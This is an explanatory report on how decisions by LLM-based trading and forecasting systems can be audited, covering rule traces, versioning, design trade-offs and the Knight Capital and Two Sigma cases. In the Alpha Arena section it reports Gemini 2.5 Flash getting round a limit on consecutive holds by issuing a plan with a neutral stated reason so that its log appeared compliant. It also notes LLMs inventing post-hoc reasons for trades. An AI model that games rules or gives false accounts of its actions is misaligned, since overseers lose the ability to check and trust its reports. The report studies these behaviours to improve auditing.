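# Auditability of decisions in AI-driven trading and forecasting systems

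## How AI-driven trading and forecasting systems decide, and what an audit asks

An AI-driven trading system is software that reads information about markets, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the orders to a broker or exchange, often without a person approving each one. An AI-driven forecasting system reads similar information but produces a probability that a person or another program then acts on. Many recent systems of both kinds contain a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to generate text. The LLM reads news, company filings and prices, proposes a trade or a forecast, and writes down its reasons. Decision rules then limit what the system can do next. A decision rule is a condition and a consequence written in code, such as "if the order costs more than the available cash, reject it", and it always gives the same result for the same inputs.

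An auditor works from outside the system to establish afterwards what it did and whether it had permission. This is difficult because the reasons for a trade come from an LLM, while the permission comes from separate rules. The LLM can give a sensible explanation for a trade that the rules should have stopped, or propose a trade for an unacceptable reason and still have it pass the rules.

Trading by computer is much older than LLMs. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the UK regulator's former code for company insiders already provided for trading plans run by a written formula or a computer program. The difference with an LLM is that its instructions can leave much more open. A program told to keep shares in an investor's employer below 25% of a portfolio only carries out a decision already made. But an LLM told to manage the same exposure "prudently" has to decide each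 time whether to sell, so an outsider cannot tell from the instruction alone why it sold.

### How common such systems are

One of the few public figures comes from Robinhood, a US retail brokerage. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect their own AI agents (programs in which an LLM calls tools and takes actions) to a dedicated account. Robinhood (2026) reports that by 29 September over 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The Information reported more than 70,000 accounts in early July, so the number roughly doubled in under three months.

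Agentic accounts are still a small part of Robinhood's business. In its October operating data, Robinhood (2026) reported 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September, so about one in 190 had opened an agentic account. These accounts hold an even smaller share of customer assets. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report of the company's third-quarter earnings call, puts the amount at more than $250 million, less than 0.1% of the $383 billion on the whole platform in October.

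The number of open accounts also does not show how many customers let an agent trade without approval, which is the figure an auditor would most want. For the agents it is building into its own app, Robinhood says that manual approval of each trade is on by default, that the customer can switch it off, and that the agent can reach only the money in the dedicated account.

### The path of one trade

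This example uses an invented fund and trade. The fund has $1,000,000 of equity (assets minus liabilities). It holds 1,400 shares of company X at $50 each, worth $70,000 or 7% of equity. At 14:03 its model outputs a proposal to buy 1,000 more shares, with the explanation "the order is 5% of equity, within the 10% limit".

To produce that proposal, the system first gathered prices, the fund's holdings and perhaps some news about X, some time before 14:03, and passed a selection to the LLM. An audit has to establish what information the system had at that minute, which is harder than it sounds. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, warns that news timestamps often show when an item was published rather than when it became available to the trading system. The latest news item may also be out of date by the time the system pairs it with the current price.

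The LLM proposes a trade and gives an explanation. Other code has to turn the proposal into an order that specifies whether to buy or sell, the quantity, a limit price (the worst price the fund will accept) and how long the order stands. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the code that runs between calls to the model the "harness", and identifies it as the place where a system either produces audit evidence or loses it. Some models give only a target, such as a larger share of the portfolio in X, and leave quantity and timing to the harness. Xia and colleagues regard this gap between the intended trade and the actual one as a serious source of error, because ignoring it means assuming that the two are the same. Their survey found the timing or terms of execution reported for only 47 of the 80 systems that produced trades and tested them in a real or simulated market.

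The system then runs pre-trade checks, which are decision rules it applies to a proposed order before the order reaches the market. The fund's 10% limit is one of them. Because rules change, each check belongs to a rule set version, an identified, unchangeable copy of all the rules and their parameters, with the time from which it was in force. As the checks run, the code produces a rule trace, which lists the rules it evaluated for this decision with their inputs and results. The LLM plays no part in producing the trace, so the trace is a different sort of evidence from the LLM's own account. Whether the order for 1,000 shares should pass depends on what the fund measures against its 10% limit, which the model's line does not make clear.

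Some builders arrange these steps differently. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a review of LLM agents that trade options, describes a system that trades with simulated money. A coded risk check runs first, and the LLM can only decline trades that the check has approved. In *AllPath* (2026), an account of a personal trading agent in daily use, a rules engine monitors the positions, and every proposal goes through a single approval queue before it is executed.

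An order that passes goes to the broker. The broker may reject it, find only some of the shares for sale, or not answer in time. A fill is the execution of all or part of an order, as confirmed by the broker or exchange. If the fund's order for 1,000 shares of X fills completely at $50 a share, the fund's cash falls by $50,000 plus fees and its holding of X grows by 1,000 shares. The next decision uses the new holding as an input, so a system that records a partial fill as complete will run its next check on a position the fund does not have.

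A decision trace is the linked record of one decision, from its inputs to its outcome. The log stores these traces and is append-only, which means the system can add entries but cannot change or remove existing ones.

### The path of one forecast

A forecasting system takes a question, estimates a probability, compares it with a threshold and acts on the result. In another invented example, the question is whether company X will report more than $2 billion of revenue for the quarter. The wording has to specify the quarter, the revenue figure and the source, or people will argue later about whether the answer was yes. The LLM reads the filings and the news and estimates the probability at 0.72.

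Suppose also that a market offers an event contract on the question at a price of 60 cents. The contract pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. (Robinhood reported 5.9 billion event contracts traded in October 2026.) If 0.72 is the right probability, the contract is worth 72 cents on average, and a buyer can expect to gain 12 cents before fees. The system's decision rule is to buy if the probability exceeds the price by at least 0.10. Here the gap is 0.12, so the system buys, and from this point the process is the same as for any other trade.

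Because of the threshold, a small difference in the LLM's number can determine whether the system trades. If the LLM had output 0.69, the gap would have been 0.09 and the system would have bought nothing. An LLM may well give slightly different numbers on two runs, so an auditor needs the number used for the decision, along with the price and threshold at that time.

A forecast may lead to a purchase, a warning to a risk officer, or no action. Xia and colleagues distinguish forecasting models from trading agents by execution: researchers can score a forecasting model's accuracy without placing trades, while an agent has to turn its forecast into orders that face real costs, thin markets and delays.

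### Explaining, reproducing and auditing

People often confuse explaining a decision with reproducing it, and either one with auditing it.

An explanation is any account, produced by a model or an attribution method, of why a decision was made. (An attribution method estimates how much each input contributed to an output.) An explanation is grounded if an auditor can find every claim in it in the recorded inputs or the rule trace, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. For example, the fund's model might have proposed the purchase because of an excited news story about X and then written a line about percentages. Every number in that line could be correct even though the percentages were not the reason for the proposal.

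Xia and colleagues worry about a related problem, in which an LLM summarises a trade afterwards and invents a strategic reason for a random failure. They recommend that the summary cite the order's identifier and a hash of the market data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. An auditor can then check, for example, whether trading costs were high at the time. This check catches false claims about the market, but not true claims that had nothing to do with the decision.

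A replay tests whether a decision can be reproduced by running it again from its recorded inputs. The result can depend on whether one compares only the final decisions or also the steps that led to them. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 recorded runs of LLM systems on made-up financial tasks. On a task about repairing faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 worked through each case three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, involving a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended with the record in quarantine, but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a human, a difference that comparing final decisions would not have revealed.

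Even an exact match doesn't show that a trade was permitted, since a system with a faulty rule will repeat a forbidden trade every time. It also doesn't show that the stated reasons are sound. Khatchadourian separately measures whether the evidence supports the claims in an output and calls this "evidence-conditioned faithfulness", though in the terms above it is a measure of grounding.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. It distinguishes auditing from auditability, which is a system's capacity to produce and keep enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. A system must have this capacity before the audit begins, because an auditor cannot recover a figure that nobody saved. Auditors weigh both explanations and replays as evidence, and much of this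 work consists of looking for mismatches between any two of the explanation, the rule trace and the executed trade.

### The four questions

For a trading or forecasting system, an audit asks:

- What happened?
- Which rule version permitted it?
- What reason did the system give, and was it the real one?
- Who answers for it?

Nian and colleagues have a similar list of five items. Theirs includes the context of an action and the trustworthiness of the evidence, but has no separate question about stated reasons. Trustworthy evidence seems better treated as a condition on all four questions, because if someone could have edited the log unnoticed, every answer based on it is in doubt. They similarly call the integrity of the evidence foundational.

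The final order alone doesn't show an auditor everything that happened. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. A record of only the sent email would omit the first attempt. The same problem can arise when an order exceeds a limit and the trading system resubmits it at a smaller size or splits it into pieces. The auditor needs the failed attempts to tell whether the system was correcting the order or evading the limit.

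An auditor needs to know which version of the rules applied, because the rules may have changed between the decision at 14:03 and the audit. Matching a decision to its version requires the time of the decision, and existing agent logs are poor at recording it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test that ran existing agents' logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules that depend on history, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

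A gap of this kind can make the question unanswerable. Nian and colleagues note that checking a record against a policy has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the policy, or compliance is undecidable from the record. They prove that the result is always undecidable when the policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant step in the record, however many events the log holds. For example, a fund that logged every order but never its holdings could produce thousands of entries and still be unable to show that it had kept to a limit on position size.

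"Why did it do that?" can mean several things. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) distinguishes between asking about an action's policy basis and asking where one of its parameters came from. The answers lie in different parts of the history. For the fund's order, the rules explain what allowed the purchase, while some data or earlier output explains why it was for 1,000 shares. A good log can settle whether the reason is grounded, but it is harder to establish whether the reason is faithful, because an ordinary log holds what went into the LLM and what came out, not the process in between.

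Responsibility for a trade can lie in choices made before the decision trace begins. A commentary from Mondaq imagines an executive who holds £250,000 of shares in their own company in a £1 million portfolio and tells an agent to keep them below 25% of the total. The executive then moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio that the agent monitors. The shares now make up about 31% of the remainder, so the agent sells. If the executive moved the cash to trigger the sale, knowing that bad results were coming, the trade may rest on inside information, even though nobody ordered the sale, the rule worked as written, and the rule trace and the agent's explanation would both be accurate. The commentary concludes that human influence now comes earlier, through the mandate, the data, the parameters and the constraints. For the fund's order, an auditor would therefore look for the people who set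 the 10% limit, put the current rules into force and chose what the model reads, as well as anyone who could have stopped the order at 14:03, whatever legal duties each of them turns out to have.

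## Deciding what the model settles and what fixed rules settle

Whoever builds a trading system has to decide which choices to leave to an LLM and which to leave to code. The more the code settles, the more an auditor can check later without relying on anything the LLM wrote. Four designs cover most of the possibilities, starting with the one that leaves least to the LLM:

- (a) Rules decide, and the LLM only writes the account.
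- (b) The LLM proposes a trade, and pre-trade checks can block it.
- (c) The LLM decides, with the rules given to it as text.
- (d) The LLM writes rules that code later executes.

Published papers often don't make clear which design a system uses. Xia and colleagues, whose survey includes 80 systems that produced and tested trades, found that papers in this field often mention position limits and kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce. When a paper mentions a 10% limit, the reader may not know whether code enforces it or the LLM is only instructed to follow it.

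### (a) Rules decide and the LLM writes the account

The fund could have a rule to sell shares of X whenever the holding passes 10% of equity. After a sale, the LLM would turn the rule trace into a paragraph for investors. If the two differ, the trace is authoritative.

Guntupalli (2026), in *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines*, tested a system of this kind on contracts rather than trades. The system searches a contract for particular clauses using 25 rules, and calls the LLM only after the rules have finished. The LLM receives the findings, not the contract, and cannot change them. Guntupalli defines the state of a run as the document, the ordered rule set, the configuration and the system version. The system is deterministic if every run with the same state gives the same output. For a trade, prices and holdings would replace the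 document.

Guntupalli ran 15 contracts 20 times each. The rules gave identical findings every time, as expected of ordinary code, while an LLM doing the whole job gave an average of 18.3 different sets of findings per contract. A smaller test on six contracts is more informative because it shows that requiring an LLM to answer in a fixed format does not make its answers identical. The LLM followed the format in all three runs on each contract, but the three outputs all differed. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.7, and a lower one might have reduced the variation.

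The rules took about 0.005 seconds per contract and the LLM's explanation took 2.6 seconds, but the explanation need not delay the decision if it is written afterwards. For controls that have to act in under a millisecond, Xia and colleagues also recommend that code stop the trading and an LLM look for the cause later.

The main drawback of fixed rules is inflexibility, because someone has to foresee every case. On 85 synthetic contracts, Guntupalli's rules raised 14 false alarms and missed 5 clauses. Two of the missed clauses were about attorneys' fees in employment contracts and used wording that no rule covered.

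The LLM can still give a false reason for a correct sale, but in this design an auditor can catch it because the rule trace records everything that produced the decision. If the explanation cites the order's identifier and a hash of the market data, as Xia and colleagues propose, the auditor can find the right trace and compare the two. This is the only one of the four designs in which an ordinary log is enough to check whether an explanation is faithful.

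### (b) The LLM proposes and pre-trade checks can block

The invented fund uses this design: the LLM chooses what to try, and the checks determine which orders reach the market. Suppose the fund's check measures the holding after the purchase. The order for 1,000 shares would bring X to 2,400 shares, worth $120,000 or 12% of equity, and the check would block it regardless of what the LLM had written about 5%. To confirm this, an auditor needs the order, the holdings, the price and the rule set version, but not the LLM's explanation.

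*The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of LLMs in financial prediction and trading, similarly recommends keeping research apart from order routing and restricting what the system can do when verification fails.

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, explains that TradeArena, a testbed for trading agents, has a separate risk layer that can block a decision, clip it (cut it to the permitted size) or annotate it before execution. Every stage writes to a shared record. Clipping makes an audit slightly harder. If a fund's limit leaves room for 600 more shares and the LLM orders 1,000, clipping would reduce the order to 600, but the LLM's explanation would still describe an order for 1,000.

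Xue measured the cost of the risk layer by switching it off. Across 120 simulated markets, the same strategy earned 4.5 percentage points less on average with the layer than without it. In return, its drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) was 1.5 points smaller, and it had 38 fewer rejected orders per market. Xue also varied how strict the layer was, in a separate simulation with three assets:

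| Largest position allowed | Return | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| 35% | 42.3% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 2.6% |

Lowering the position size limit from 35% to 20% reduced returns a lot and drawdown only a little. The turnover limits changed too, so position size may not account for all of the difference. The tests also used a strategy based on fixed signals instead of an LLM, so they show how much a risk layer can reduce returns, but not how well it restrains an LLM.

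Another of Xue's experiments did use LLMs, which divided a portfolio among 51 US stocks every hour for 40 hours. Xue found that the LLMs proposed large weights on pairs of stocks that tend to move together, and gave reasons that treated each company separately. The risk layer cut these positions, but a check only enforces the rules someone has put into it. Under the fund's 10% limit per company, holdings of 9% in X and 9% in a close competitor would both pass, even though bad news for their industry could make both fall together, like a single 18% holding.

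The checks can also influence the LLM if it reads their results before its next decision. When Xue gave LLMs false reports of repeated violations, some became too cautious. An auditor of such a system therefore has to treat the risk reports as inputs and check that they were true.

The checks add almost no delay. In Guntupalli's system, each extra rule took about 0.13 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay came from the LLM.

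### (c) The LLM decides with the rules given as text

In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human intervention, in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each LLM received market data, the state of its account, and written instructions about fees, position sizing and output format every two to three minutes. Code restricted it to six coins and four actions (buy, sell, hold or close), but the LLM chose the size of each position. It also had to write an exit plan with a price for taking profit, a price for cutting losses and a condition that would void the plan.

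In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used leverage on a $10,259 account to buy 0.62 bitcoin, a position of about $67,000. It planned to take profit at $111,000, cut its losses at $106,361, and abandon the trade if a momentum indicator fell below 40. It reviewed the position 443 times over almost 16 hours and held it each time, until the price reached the target and an automatic order closed the trade. Code enforced the profit target, while the momentum condition seems to have depended on the model checking it at each review.

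Other LLMs were less consistent. In trial runs before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans and closed positions early more often than the others, and Nof1 was still investigating why. GPT-5 used the phrase "EMA20 reclaim" (a price recovering to its recent average) in a plan and later expressed uncertainty about how to apply it. A small version of Qwen 3 bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take a 0.5% profit at 4,477.47, only about 0.3% higher. After identifying the error in its reasoning and hesitating, it held the position instead of taking the profit.

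Nof1 also tried a variant that allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a command to set a trading plan, gave a neutral reason for it, and went back to holding. A log of only its actions and stated reasons would have shown it complying with the rule.

Some failures came from the wording of the instructions. When Nof1 used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, the LLMs behaved inconsistently until it defined the terms. This sensitivity also let Nof1 change how the LLMs traded just by editing the text. When fees were consuming the profits in early runs, it rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger positions.

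In this design, only the LLM's output is authoritative. Outsiders could confirm Alpha Arena's trades on the exchange's public records and read the market data that each LLM received. But Nof1 had not published the system prompt containing the standing instructions, so outsiders could not check the trades against them. Even with the prompt, an auditor could establish only what the LLM had read and whether each trade happened to comply. Newer LLMs may well follow instructions more reliably than those of 2025, but a good compliance record would still not show that the next trade had to comply.

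The contest's financial results don't show whether the LLMs followed their instructions either, because an LLM can lose money while following them or make money while ignoring them. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six LLMs lost money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a gain of 22.3% for Qwen and a loss of more than 62% for GPT-5.

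### (d) The LLM writes rules that code later executes

In this design, the LLM writes a rule once, and code applies it to every later trade without calling the LLM again. The LLM has more influence than in the other designs because one rule can determine thousands of decisions.

Xia and colleagues describe systems that look for trading signals by having an LLM turn an idea about the market into code, testing the code on past prices, and using the result to guide the next attempt. One system, *Automate Strategy Finding*, reported a cumulative return of 53.17% on an index of 50 Shanghai stocks. Xia and colleagues treat the figure as illustrative only, because they could not establish the system's trading costs or how it separated past data from test data. Because some rule will fit the past by chance after enough attempts, they want researchers to report the number of attempts and to run the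 final test on data that the LLM has never received feedback from.

Once a rule is in force, its code is authoritative. It runs quickly, and an auditor can rerun it and get the same result. But the code may misstate the policy from the start. Suppose the fund's policy is "no more than 10% of equity in any one company" and an LLM translates it into code that divides the value of the order, rather than the total holding, by equity. The order for X comes to 5% and passes, as does an identical order the next day. An auditor who reruns the code will find that the rule allowed both. The code repeats this error every time, whereas an LLM that misread the policy under design (c) might read it correctly the next time.

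Xia and colleagues recommend testing such translations against a fixed set of cases instead of relying on the LLM's assurance. For the fund, one case would be a purchase that raises a holding from 7% to 12%, which the code must reject.

### The case against fixed rules

Fixed rules can misfire because they are applied literally. One of Guntupalli's false alarms came from a contract that capped liability in general but had an "unlimited" exception, which triggered the rule for unlimited indemnity. Trading rules can misfire in the same way. Suppose a fund limits each order to 1,500 shares when shares in company X cost $50, intending to cap orders at $75,000. If the company then splits each share into ten, the rule caps orders at about $7,500. An LLM given news of the split would probably identify the limit as outdated.

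Fixed rules also become outdated. Xia and colleagues note that market patterns decay and that trading agents that do not adapt get worse quickly. Xue's tests on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether suggest that a fixed limit can reduce losses in one period and gains in another. From 2021 to 2023, the strategy lost 15.9% with the risk layer and 35.1% without it. From 2024 to 2026, it gained 2.1% with the layer and 39.5% without it.

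Part of the reply is that a rule for choosing trades stops working when the pattern it relies on ends, whereas a limit doesn't rely on a forecast. A cap of 10% per company reflects how much the fund is willing to risk on one company, so a change in the market doesn't make it wrong. The cap may still cost money, as it did in Xue's later period, but nobody knew beforehand which period was coming.

Fixed rules can also respond to changing conditions if they take the right measurements as inputs. Xia and colleagues give this example of a limit on the weight of one asset:

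limit = the smaller of (maximum weight) and (risk budget ÷ risk per unit)

Suppose the maximum weight is 10%, the risk budget is 0.4% of equity, and the risk per unit is the share's typical daily move. If X typically moves 2% a day, dividing the budget by that move gives 20%, so the 10% maximum applies. If X starts moving 8% a day, the limit falls to 5%, and the fund, which already holds 7%, can't buy any more. An auditor can recompute the limit for any minute from the recorded inputs.

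This doesn't help with a change that nobody thought to measure, such as the share split. Someone has to notice the change and activate a new rule set version, and the fund may miss good trades in the meantime. That seems acceptable in exchange for a limit on losses. When a rule blocks too much, the rule trace records the rejection, so people can find the problem and correct the rule, whereas an LLM that wrongly sets a limit aside may leave only a plausible explanation.

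### Choosing a design for each action

A system does not need one design throughout. Its builders can list everything it can do, including actions other than trades, and ask of each one:

1. Can someone reverse it? The fund can cancel an unfilled order, but it can only offset a filled one by trading again at whatever the price is by then.
2. How large could it be? This means the most that could go wrong, not the usual amount.
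3. Can code compute the limit from data available at the time? It can for "10% of equity", but not for "avoid unreliable news".

If code can compute the limit, it should enforce it, however capable the LLM is. If it can't, the LLM can use its judgement on actions that are small and reversible. Large or irreversible ones need a person's approval, or a cruder limit that code *can* compute. For the fund, the results might be:

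| Action | Reversible? | Largest size | Computable limit? | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy more X | Only at a new price | 10% of equity | Yes | LLM proposes, code checks (b) |
| Sell X when it passes 10% | Only at a new price | The excess over 10% | Yes | Code decides, LLM explains (a) |
| Skip a purchase because the news looks unreliable | Yes, at a new price | One missed trade | No | LLM, with written guidance (c) |
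| Change how the code measures the 10% limit | Yes, but not the trades made meanwhile | Every later trade | No | LLM may draft (d), a person approves |
| Move cash out of the account | Often not | All the cash | Only for the amount | A person |

Small actions also add up. A system that runs every three minutes around the clock, as Alpha Arena's did, makes 480 decisions a day. If each one could place a $500 order, the fund could trade $240,000 in a day, almost a quarter of its equity, even though each order was small. The fund would therefore also need a limit on the daily total, which code can easily compute.

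## Writing, versioning and deploying the decision rules

When code enforces a limit, an auditor can recompute the result if the rule has only one possible result for each order. "No more than 10% of equity in any one company" doesn't meet that standard because it doesn't specify which price to use, whether to count orders that the fund has sent but the broker hasn't filled, whether exactly 10% is acceptable, or what happens when the price feed fails. If the policy leaves these questions open, the programmer will answer them, perhaps without noticing.

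### Writing the rule

In pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), the fund's position limit could look like this:

```
RULE position_limit (buy orders only)

Inputs
  order_shares   whole number of shares
  held_shares    whole number of shares, from the broker's records
  open_shares    whole number of shares in unfilled buy orders
  price          US dollars per share, with its time
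  equity         US dollars, with its time

Parameters
  cap            0.10 (fraction of equity, from 0 to 1)
  max_age        5 seconds for price, 60 seconds for equity

1. If an input is missing or has the wrong type: DEFER
2. If price or equity is older than its max_age: DEFER
3. holding_after = (held_shares + open_shares + order_shares) × price
4. If holding_after > cap × equity: BLOCK
5. Otherwise: ALLOW
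```

For the order at 14:03, with no other orders open, step 3 gives (1,400 + 0 + 1,000) × $50 = $120,000. The cap is 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, so the rule blocks the order. A holding of exactly $100,000 would pass, because step 4 blocks only amounts above the cap.

Each number has a type and a unit because numbers without them are easy to misread. If someone entered the cap as 10, meaning 10%, the code would apply a cap of ten times equity, or $10 million. The code should refuse to load a cap outside the range 0 to 1.

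The rule counts open orders because confirmed holdings lag behind what the fund has committed to buy. Suppose the cap were 12% and the system sent the order for 1,000 shares twice before the first one filled. A rule that used only confirmed holdings would calculate a position of $120,000 both times and allow both orders, leaving the fund with 3,400 shares, or 17% of equity. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

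The rules need a separate step for missing data, because code may otherwise replace a missing value with zero. If the number of held shares were missing and treated as zero, the calculated holding after the purchase would be $50,000, or 5% of equity, and the order would pass.

Old or wrong data can be just as harmful. In October 2011 Knight Capital, a US broker, used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its desks was still quoting prices from that data. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight lost nearly $7.5 million and had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

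DEFER holds the order while the system requests fresh data. It needs a deadline, or the order could wait for hours and then go out for a reason that no longer applies. The fund could block a purchase that is still deferred after 30 seconds. A deferred sale may need to go to a person instead, since blocking it would keep the fund in a position it is trying to leave.

A rule can also return REDUCE, which makes the order smaller, though this one doesn't. Blocking an order is easier to audit than reducing it, because the LLM then has to propose any smaller order itself, with a new explanation.

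Several rules apply to most orders, and the sequence in which they run can change the result. Suppose the fund also had a rule that cut any order above 500 shares to 500. If that rule ran first, the position limit would apply to a total of 1,900 shares worth $95,000, or 9.5% of equity, and the fund would buy 500 shares. If the position limit ran first, it would block the whole order. The fund could want either result, so the rule set has to specify the sequence.

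One workable convention is to evaluate every rule on the original order and apply the strictest result, with BLOCK the strictest, followed by DEFER, REDUCE and ALLOW. The code should continue after the first BLOCK so that the rule trace shows whether the order also failed other rules.

Someone at the fund may still want to send a blocked order. The European Commission permits this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The log would then show a BLOCK followed by a named person's override. Raising the cap for a few minutes would also let the order through, but it would admit any others that arrived in that time.

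### What a version contains

Until 14:00 on the day of the trade, the fund's cap was 12%. The change to 10% created a new rule set version:

| | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | position_limit, as above | The same |
| Cap | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Data definitions | Equity is assets minus liabilities; price is the last trade | The same |
| In force | Until 14:00 | From 14:00 |
| Author | Risk analyst | Risk analyst |
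| Approver | Head of risk | Head of risk |
| Largest holding allowed | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Result for the 14:03 order | ALLOW | BLOCK |

The order takes the holding to exactly 12% of equity, so a server still running version 6 at 14:03 would allow it. But if the share price were $50.01, the holding would be worth $120,024 against a cap of about $120,002, and version 6 would block the order too. An auditor whose records gave the price only to the nearest dollar couldn't tell which result was correct.

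The two versions have identical code, but changing one number reverses the result. A parameter change is therefore a rule change and needs a new version, just as a code change does. The same is true of a change to a data definition. Suppose the fund had borrowed $250,000, bringing its total assets to $1,250,000, and someone redefined "equity" as total assets. The $120,000 holding would then be 9.6% of "equity", and version 7 would allow the order even though neither the code nor the cap had changed.

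European regulators also define changes by their effects. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary of guidance that the EU's markets regulator issued in February 2026, explains that firms must retest after any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk profile. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* adds the guidance's warning that small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, the fund could go from 10% to 12% in four half-point steps, none of which looks important. To catch this, it should compare each new version with the last fully tested version, which may not be the previous one.

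The European Commission requires firms to record when someone made a material change to their trading software, who made it, who approved it and what it was. To audit a single trade, an auditor also needs to know when the change took effect. If the analyst finished version 7 at 11:20 and the head of risk approved it at 13:10, the auditor still cannot tell from those times which cap applied to a trade at 14:03.

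The effective time needs a time zone, and the servers need accurate clocks, since a server whose clock is an hour slow would keep using version 6 until 15:00. Version 7 should also specify what happens to orders that passed under version 6 and are still unfilled at 14:00. The safest option is probably to check them again under version 7 and cancel any that fail.

Version numbers are convenient, but two different files can both be labelled "version 7". A single hash of the code, parameters and data definitions identifies the contents. Each server should calculate this hash from the version it is running and write it into every rule trace. If servers instead copied the version number from the fund's release schedule, a server still running version 6 would label its result "version 7", and the trace would wrongly show the auditor that version 7 had allowed a 12% holding.

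The LLM's instructions may also contain the cap. If so, they hold a second copy of the parameter and should be included in the version.

### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

In August 2012 Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to update one server. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's platform and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. A New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders was due to start on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part.

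The SEC traced the failure to an old function called Power Peg, which the new code was supposed to replace. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

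The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting it to "yes" now switched on the retail programme on servers with the new code, but on a server with only the old code it still switched on Power Peg, which no longer had any way to stop.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

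Between about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the open, seven servers processed their orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, including for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded these as complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million executions for 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning) in 74 others.

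Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raise alerts or halt orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Several records could have revealed the problem earlier:

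| Record | Earliest time it could have helped |
|---|---|
| The code version on each of the eight servers | Before 1 August |
| The "Power Peg disabled" e-mails, sent as alerts | 8:01, about an hour and a half before the open |
| Shares ordered by customers beside shares sent out by SMARS | Soon after the open |
| The account's position beside its $2 million limit | Soon after the open |

The first record would have been the most useful, because it would have identified the faulty server as well as the fault. The last would have shown staff that something was wrong but not which system was responsible, because the account held positions from several sources. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

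Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) describes as its first under a rule on brokers' access to markets. No LLM was involved, and every server ran its code as written. An auditor who reran only the new code would have found that it processed the 212 orders correctly.

### Two Sigma: parameters changed after approval

At Knight, new code failed to reach one machine. At Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on the forecasts of computer models, staff could change a model's parameters after the firm had approved the model.

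The SEC brought a case against Two Sigma in January 2025. According to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, staff had reported that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the trading models, and the firm waited four years to address the problem. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

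In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former researcher at Two Sigma, and prosecutors charged him with fraud. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly altered at least 14 models from November 2021 to August 2023. He had presented the models' forecasts as unique, but his changes allegedly made them replicate those of the firm's other models.

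Copied forecasts can do damage even when the original is good. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of ten models to decide how much to buy. If two of those forecasts are undisclosed copies of a third, that forecast counts three times, and the firm may buy far more because of it than it intended. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes altered the amounts, concentrations and frequencies of Two Sigma's trades and caused at least $165 million of harm to certain clients.

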